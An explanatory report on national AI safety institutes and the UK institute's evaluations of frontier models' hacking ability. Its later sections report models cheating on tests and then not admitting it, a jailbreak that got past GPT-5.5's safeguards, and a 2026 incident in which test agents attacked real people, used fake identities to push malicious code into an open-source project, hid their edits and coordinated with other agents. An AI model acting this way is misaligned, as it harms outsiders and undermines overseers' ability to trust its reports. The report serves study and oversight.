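# What National AI Safety Institutes Do: Expertise, Industry Coordination, Open Tools and Advice to Government

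## What national AI safety institutes are and what they are expected to do

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and passes its findings to ministers, companies and other governments. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen jurisdictions now have one or have decided to found one. The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few can compel a company to do anything. The British body has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025 and the American one has changed its name twice, but "AI safety institute" remains the usual term for this type of body.

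### Why governments created them

The British institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and gave £100 million. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why the government made the taskforce permanent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible, published this policy paper. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

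Governments set up the institutes largely because they lacked information about the most advanced AI models. The companies that built these models ran most of the tests themselves, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Officials who might have to write rules for AI knew much less about it than the companies that would have to follow them. DSIT also argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would really help an attacker, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states keep that information classified.

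Developers also had no clear channel for telling officials what they had found, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell rival firms. DSIT thought a public body could serve as a "trusted intermediary".

DSIT acknowledged a weakness in the plan. The institute's work would depend on access to frontier models, and that access rested on a pledge the leading companies had made to the prime minister earlier in 2023. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) suggest that companies may keep such a pledge because turning a government body away risks stricter rules later. They consider this likely, not certain. If they are right, companies should become less willing to give access voluntarily as the threat of legislation recedes.

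The institutes drew much of their expertise from companies and universities. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding at the US institute, compared with dozens of researchers and around £100 million at the UK one. By October 2026 the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, said it had over 100 technical staff. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its staff came from British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies.

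### The functions, as founders and analysts describe them

DSIT gave the new institute three functions. The first was to evaluate advanced AI systems, and it named four areas for early tests:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology;
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

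The next function was foundational research. DSIT reasoned that evaluations might have inherent limits and that governments would need more than a measurement of risk. It had in mind better evaluation methods, safety research that industry was neglecting, and practical governance tools, such as secure ways to test a model with sensitive data. The last function was information exchange through voluntary channels between the institute and policymakers, companies, academics, foreign governments and the public.

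A year later, Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the "first wave", and drew up a different list. It has research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. Standards are on the list because of the American and Japanese institutes. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that normally produces technical guidelines and has no regulatory powers. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. It planned to survey the field, examine other people's evaluation methods and help create standards. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an expert workshop at Oxford whose participants took much the same view, seeing the institutes as evaluators of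 models, developers of standards and coordinators of third parties.

These lists overlap a good deal, and together they describe four kinds of work. The first is independent expertise, which covers DSIT's evaluations, most of its foundational research, and what IAPS calls research. The second is neutral coordination of industry, which covers the half of DSIT's information exchange that is with companies and is part of what IAPS calls cooperation. The third is advice to government, which covers the other half of that exchange, with officials at home and abroad, and amounts to bringing research into policy. The fourth is open evaluation tools, which are harder to find in the founding documents. DSIT mentions "technical tools" as a product of research, but it became clear that publishing tools could be a separate function only after the UK institute released its testing software, Inspect.

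Standards can involve all four functions. A guideline on testing may start as a research finding, spread because companies agree to it or because free software includes it, and later become part of a law.

### The main bodies

Nearly all these institutes are part of a ministry or an agency. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the European think tank CFG, distinguishes institutes that governments built from scratch, as in Britain and the United States, from those that took over an existing organization, as in Singapore and the European Union. The EU AI Office is the outlier because it enforces the EU's AI Act. It can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024), written for the OECD's AI observatory. CFG's survey states in a heading that the office is not an AI safety institute,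 although it represents the EU in the institutes' international network.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Parent body | Legal power over developers | Details as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, until its dissolution in July 2026 | None | Nov. 2026 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | Nov. 2026 |
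| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (the Digital Trust Centre) | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None | 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | 2024 |
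| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defense and National Security | None | 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | None | 2025 |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | 2025–26 |
| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | Enforces the AI Act; can demand information and apply sanctions | 2024 |

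Entries like these go out of date quickly. According to the Institute for Government, the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the British AI safety institute's parent department in July 2026 and split its functions three ways. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital services went to the culture department. An AI Taskforce now operates from the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's website still listed the abolished department as its parent.

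The number of countries with their own institutes is also growing. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, names Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as additional examples.

### What an evaluation is, and what it is not

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The tester picks a danger, such as a model helping an unskilled person break into a computer network, and writes tasks that stand in for it. The model attempts the tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the tester scores the results. A separate team may attack the safeguards, looking for phrasings that get the model to answer questions it should refuse. The institute then tells the developer what it found. A researcher at the UK institute told The Star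 that the companies then try to fix the problem and report back.

DSIT said that the institute's evaluations are not pass/fail tests and do not set conditions for release. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to launch one.

A developer can test its own systems with the same methods an institute uses, but the two differ in who picks the tests and who can check the answers. *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, drew on interviews with dozens of specialists. It argued that commercial incentives lead companies to concentrate on performance and on failures that would embarrass them, which may not be the failures that would hurt the public most.

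To certify a product or a firm, an authorized body checks it against a written standard and issues a certificate that buyers can rely on. Frontier AI has few settled standards, so the closest proposals would certify the testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK institute help write requirements for private firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them.

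An AI safety institute has no legal power to delay a model's launch, even if it finds a serious fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts this with medicines regulators, which can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

How much an evaluation can find depends on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts through a programming interface and reads the replies. White-box access also lets the tester examine the numerical parameters that produce those replies. It also matters which version of the model is tested. A developer usually trains a finished model further so that it refuses dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only that later version may mistake a refusal for an inability. Variengien and Martinet regard both distinctions as pivotal, and think access through a programming interface may be too little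 for a thorough evaluation. There is still no agreed minimum level of access. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from a meeting of around 40 specialists convened by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes current practice as fragmented and largely dependent on the companies, with no shared working definition of access.

Some problems remain even when testers have generous access. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that a company can train a model on the questions a tester will ask, which inflates or distorts the score. Small changes after the test can alter a model's behavior, so the public may get a different version from the one the institute tested. The same model can also be a component of a homework helper or a medical triage service, and a laboratory test of the model provides little evidence about the safety of either. These problems affect any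 tester, public or private. Because of them, an evaluation should be read as evidence about particular capabilities and safeguards on a particular date.

### Three senses of neutrality

People who call these institutes neutral can mean that they are independent of the companies they test, of the ministers they serve, or of the rivalry between states.

Public money helps an institute stay independent of the companies, but it still relies on them for access and recruits from them. DSIT's plan also allowed for company staff on secondment. Araujo and colleagues discuss the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to share the outlook of the firms it oversees. They also report a worry that a cooperative arrangement that seems to be working may weaken support for binding rules.

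The UK institute was founded as part of a ministry and has little formal independence from ministers. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts and become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Two months later, the institute's directors publicly addressed the head of government in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). These close ties bring technical findings to people who can act on them, but those people also have other interests that an awkward finding could harm. DSIT's founding paper expressed the hope that safer AI would speed up adoption in Britain, and a minister who shares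 that hope has an interest in what the institute reports.

As for rivalry between states, Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute can be an "honest broker" because it is not the product of either AI superpower. CEPA says it enjoys respect in both Washington and Brussels, but traces its strong partnership with the US government to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of English-speaking countries, which is hardly a credential in Beijing. The American center makes no claim to neutrality here. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official statement of its duties, the center is to evaluate "adversary" systems, represent US interests abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. (Super Intelligence, or SI, has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since autumn 2026.)

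These forms of independence can conflict. An institute funded by taxes can displease a company without risking its budget, but it cannot easily displease its minister. If it relied on industry fees instead, the reverse would be true. The security clearances that let it test for weapons risks also tie it to one state's intelligence services, which gives other states reason for caution. Such dependence does not make a particular measurement wrong. It is more likely to affect which models the institute tests, what it publishes and when, and how it words the summary.

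### Should institutes set standards or advise regulators?

Much of the argument over standards depends on a distinction that Araujo and colleagues draw between developing a standard and setting one. Developing a standard means working out good practice and writing it down, while setting one means turning that text into a rule that people have to act on, often with enforcement. The American center develops standards. NIST, for example, is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a model gives to someone attempting a task. The EU, by contrast, sets standards. A company there may decline to follow the official code of practice, but must then prove by more burdensome means that it complies with the law. In 2024, Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science.

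Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, sees an important role for the institutes in international standards. The main argument for this is speed. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) take years to produce a standard, partly because they consult widely, and few have specialists in frontier AI. But wide consultation is also why other countries and companies accept the result, and a young institute with a technical staff cannot secure that acceptance on its own. CEPA also objects that companies will face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards. On balance, the case for the institutes helping to develop standards looks much stronger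 than the case for letting them set standards.

Hardly anyone objects to an institute advising regulators, but people disagree about whether it should have regulatory powers itself, or at least work alongside a body that does. Araujo and colleagues think most institutes do better without such powers. A small technical body can move quickly and stay out of political fights, and it can collaborate with companies more easily if another agency handles regulation. They grant, however, that rules might be technically sounder if the people who wrote them also did the testing.

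In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute took the opposite view, arguing that the UK institute should work with sector regulators and that legislation should give both the power to demand models and training data and to block unsafe releases. It argued that testing is meaningless without the power to block. It expected such a system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps paid for by a levy on industry. In July 2026 it proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The two positions are now closer, because the institute could remain purely technical under this proposal.

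Neither has much evidence. CFG supported the case for separation with the EU AI Office's slow start. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had no chief scientist and no head of its safety unit, while the US institute had hired Christiano within 74 days. But that is one office inside a large bureaucracy, and hiring speed is not evidence of what legal access might later yield. The Ada Lovelace Institute relied in 2024 on reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute early access to their latest models. Araujo and colleagues note that the institute denied those reports. The voluntary system has since done better than the reports suggested, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for it. CEPA counts more than 30 frontier models evaluated, and says that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found over a dozen flaws that could have helped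 users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed by launch. Still, OpenAI fixed them by choice, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November 2026, no longer regard the companies' goodwill as certain.

Another question is who should do the testing. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) considers state testing, a private market of evaluators, or a mix of the two, and draws on other industries for guidance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri favor a mix in which the UK institute supplies shared tools and helps private firms become trusted providers. They warn that the institute's technical staff is easily overstretched, and that such a wide remit would need a deliberate political decision.

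Germany has yet to make most of these choices. The government decided on June 8, 2026 to found an institute, but its scope is unsettled, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues for setting it up as a GmbH, a limited company under private law, largely because that would give the institute more freedom over pay.

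## Independent testing: the UK institute's cyber evaluations of frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. For many of these evaluations, it has published the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scores, so outsiders can follow the work from when a developer grants access to when the results are published.

### Joint tests with the United States in 2024

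The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and to share access to them. AISI published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, and for OpenAI's o1 on December 18. Both were pre-deployment tests, in which the developer gives access to a model before its public release.

NIST's (2024) technical report on o1 describes how the American team used Cybench, a public collection of hacking exercises, how often it ran each task, what the runs cost and how uncertain the scores were. The team also reviewed transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, which is slow work because many of the o1 transcripts ran to dozens of pages. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic review of 6,390 of its test transcripts, which found refusals and faulty tools.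 A pass rate counts both as failures, although neither is evidence that the model lacked the skill.

The models of that period were weak hackers. The best of them could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

### How AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave only a small group access to it. The company thought the model's hacking ability was so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Before the announcement, Anthropic had given AISI a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Later that month, OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, one close to the planned launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests.

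AISI gave both models short security puzzles, which specialists call capture-the-flag tasks. The model has to find and use a weakness in a simulated system to reach a hidden string of characters, the flag. A program checks the answer, so no one has to judge how good an attempt was. The suite has 95 of these puzzles at four levels of difficulty, and two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones. Each model made five attempts at each puzzle. On the two easier levels it could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on the two harder levels up to 50 million. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The count includes everything the model reads as well as what it writes, so an agent that keeps rereading its own notes uses up tokens quickly.)

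A puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps on many machines, so AISI also built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. A model gets ten attempts at a range, each with up to 100 million tokens, and AISI records how many steps it completes and whether it reaches the end.

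AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved the expert puzzles in 73% of its attempts. No model could complete these puzzles before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-computer part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

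AISI's results for GPT-5.5 first appeared in the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts at expert puzzles, with a margin of error of 15.9 points. Given five attempts at each puzzle, it solved 90.5% of them at least once, with a margin of 12.9 points. That was the highest five-attempt score AISI had recorded. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4% on single attempts and 71.4% with five. The margins are wide because there are few expert puzzles. The percentages and margins are consistent with a set of 21, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 within five attempts and GPT-5.4 15.

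AISI's own post on GPT-5.5 came out within two weeks and gave slightly different figures. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%. If there are 21 expert puzzles with five attempts each, that lead is three attempts out of 105, and AISI described it as within the margin of error.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish both ranges.

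| Model | Source | Expert puzzles, average success | The Last Ones finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | AISI, April 2026 | 73% | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | The Decoder, from AISI's post | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
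| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 | Not given |

GPT-5.5's number of successes on The Last Ones rose from one to three within weeks, but such differences are hard to interpret in small samples. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60% (95% confidence interval), so the table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the earlier Mythos checkpoint. The newer checkpoint's success at Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before. AISI pointed out that this jump came from a later version of the same model, without a new release.

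Results also depend heavily on how testers count successes. OpenAI ran its own set of 15 simulated attacks, gave GPT-5.5 16 tries at each, and counted a scenario as passed if at least one try succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15, or 93%. Under that rule it would also have passed The Last Ones, even though it failed nine times out of ten in the result OpenAI reported. The rule makes sense for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but less so where a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

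AISI's ranges have no defenders or security monitoring, they don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it announced ranges with active defenses as its next step. It also advised organizations to take basic security measures, such as installing security updates and controlling access.

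Skeptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI reports that some point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of imminent disaster, but a weaker one to AISI's finding, which concerned undefended networks and did not forecast what criminals would do. Despite the similar scores, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT, with safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted.

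### More computing budget, higher scores

Testers usually limit how many tokens or steps an agent may use, because long runs cost money. For years these limits made little difference, since most models got stuck early and gained little from a larger budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed with the models released since November 2025. AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on part of its private test set, and Irregular raised it to 1,000 turns on part of its own. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

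AISI gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. To see how that happens, suppose a tester makes 40 attempts, lets each run to 50 million tokens, and notes how many tokens the model had used when it found the flag. The success rate for any smaller budget is then

success rate at budget *t* = (attempts that found the flag within *t* tokens) ÷ (all attempts).

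| Budget per attempt | Attempts that have succeeded by then | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| 10 million tokens | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| 50 million tokens | 12 of 40 | 30% |

All three rows describe the same model and the same 40 attempts. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would record 38 failures, ten of which would have succeeded with a budget of 50 million. The middle row follows from a pattern in AISI's data, in which each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points, and 10 million is exactly halfway in doublings. By the same pattern, the next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens per attempt.

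This kind of testing is still cheap per attempt. At the 50 million limit, AISI paid about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, the 40 attempts would cost $400, or about $33 per success. Irregular proposes using the cost per success to estimate whether an attack would be economical. However, the total cost rises quickly for a whole test suite with repeated attempts and many models.

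*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and other AISI researchers (2026), then tested how general the effect is. The main experiment covered six models, three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public tests in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. All six used the same tools and instructions and made repeated attempts. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could keep going. The researchers added existing results from AISI's cyber tests for ten models on 71 puzzles and five models on The Last Ones.

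On the puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points, and scores on one of the two software tests barely rose beyond the test's usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or seeing whether an exploit succeeds. In the cyber tests, the software also told the model whether it had completed the task, so these scores are for agents that are told when to stop.

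The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be advancing. AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. In February 2026 it estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best recent models from about 2 hours to about 14, and made the past year's trend around 60% steeper.

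The 14-hour figure deserves some caution. In May, the longest puzzle in the suite would take a human 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more, so the figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve past the data. AISI had timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. But the direction of the effect is clear even from single tasks. With the 2.5 million cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time.

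AISI nevertheless keeps the low cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-term trend. It needs to test older and newer models under the same conditions to compare them, and without the cap the newest models succeed too often for their horizon to be calculated. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, because an attacker can use more tokens.

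Some developers do this research on their own models, but it is harder for one company to compare its rivals' models under identical conditions, especially unreleased versions. A company judging whether its own model crosses a danger threshold also has little commercial reason to pay for a larger budget that makes the model look more dangerous. AISI has neither problem, but the tester need not be a government body. Irregular is a private firm, and most of the models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues were already on sale. Mythos Preview was the exception, and testing it required Anthropic to supply the checkpoint.

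### Five models, all of which cheated

A low budget makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating can make it look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules. These tasks require hacking, but only of a specified target. A model cheats if it looks up the solution online or probes the test software for the answer. AISI doesn't use the word to imply an intent to deceive.

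AISI had a second AI model read the full record of each attempt and flag cheating, which no one had instructed the tested models to do. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor probably misses some cases, they treat the results as lower bounds on cheating.

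The rates are in Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, based on 475 attempts per model, which would be five for each of the 95 puzzles:

| Model | Developer | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

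That is about 67 attempts for GPT-5.4 and 37 for Mythos Preview. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, but the gaps between adjacent models in the table are too small to mean much, and five attempts at the same puzzle are not independent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI thinks cheating depends a good deal on the details of a model's training, not just its raw ability.

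When asked afterward, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works was not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The analysis of reasoning left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because AISI did not have full access to theirs.

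In the most striking case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model was so persistent in trying to get around this that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, setting off a security alert. It did no damage. Later in 2026, AISI disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

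AISI says that it reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, including those for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. It admits that this might not hold for more capable models, which could find ways to cheat that are harder to spot. Manual review also takes time, and developers release models quickly.

Other testers have also found agents cheating. The American center, then called CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), found cheating with a tool it built to search its old transcripts. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research nonprofit. The discovery therefore did not require a government institute. AISI's contribution was to test two companies' models on the same tasks with the same monitor and to publish the results with the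 models' names. Few readers would trust such a comparison from a developer, because it would be grading its competitors.

### How independent is the testing?

AISI chooses and runs its own capability tests, which are funded by taxes. But the developer decides whether and how early AISI gets a model, which version it gets, and whether it can see the model's reasoning or use a copy that refuses fewer requests. A developer can therefore limit what the tests can show without changing any scores, as with the missing reasoning records for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

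The developer has more influence when AISI tests safeguards. For GPT-5.5, AISI looked for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals. Its specialists took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. Because the requests came from OpenAI, the test covered only cases OpenAI had thought of and couldn't show whether the company had overlooked an important category.

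This is also one of the best-documented cases of a finding leading to changes. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI reported the jailbreak. AISI then tried to check the final configuration but could not, because the version OpenAI had provided was set up incorrectly. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its separate outside testing campaigns had found and verified. No outside party has confirmed that the fix for the jailbreak AISI found worked, and GPT-5.5 went on sale without that confirmation.

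Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. The public usually gets a count like this one, with little about what the flaws were or whether the company fixed them. There is good reason to withhold the details, because they would help attackers, but without them outsiders can't judge how serious a flaw was or how well a repair works.

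The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. This is overstated, since no company pays AISI or writes its capability tests. But the companies do decide whether to give AISI access, and outsiders can't rerun its puzzles because AISI keeps them private. Keeping them private also stops developers from training models on the answers.

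Another complaint is that there are too few tests. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi called the card's tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would detect a new dangerous ability. thezvi proposed that every developer run every test that any of them runs, which would also allow comparisons. AISI already does part of this by giving the same puzzles to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Such comparisons led AISI to conclude that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the risk may therefore grow even if no company trains a model specifically to hack.

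Outsiders can at least compare AISI's results with those of other testers. METR's data imply that time horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved seven of its 11 long hacking scenarios, compared with five for GPT-5.4. The US center also found GPT-5.5 better than earlier GPT models on puzzles, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in manual testing. The testers' agreement that GPT-5.5 was stronger than its predecessors is some evidence that it was, although they differ on how much. However, they all got their access from OpenAI, and the accounts of the Irregular and US tests come from OpenAI's system card.

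AISI depends on the developers, but it has still published a good deal that they must have found unwelcome, including the six-hour jailbreak and the cheating rates. In late September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI did not obviously retaliate. After the jailbreak report, AISI was able to quote the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could not do for the two previous models. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence that dependence has not made AISI timid, because outsiders cannot see which findings it has softened or held back.

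The more immediate danger is that a developer withholds a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. For Anthropic it was the second time in a month. The White House had asked for the delay, and access resumed after 17 days. Calls for regulation were growing by October, when Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

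## When testing went wrong: the UK institute's incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked real people and organizations over the internet. No one had instructed them to. AISI disclosed the attacks a week after discovering them, and spent about two months tightening its security before resuming most of its testing.

### What the agents did

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, the evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to solve a security challenge in one of these simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Both were standard practice in its cyber tests.

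AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. In ten of those runs an agent went beyond its task and acted against outsiders, and AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | Not given | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in about one run in five. That rate is only a rough guide, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

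A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. GPT-5.6 Sol did less, using public internet services to connect attack tools it had set up, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

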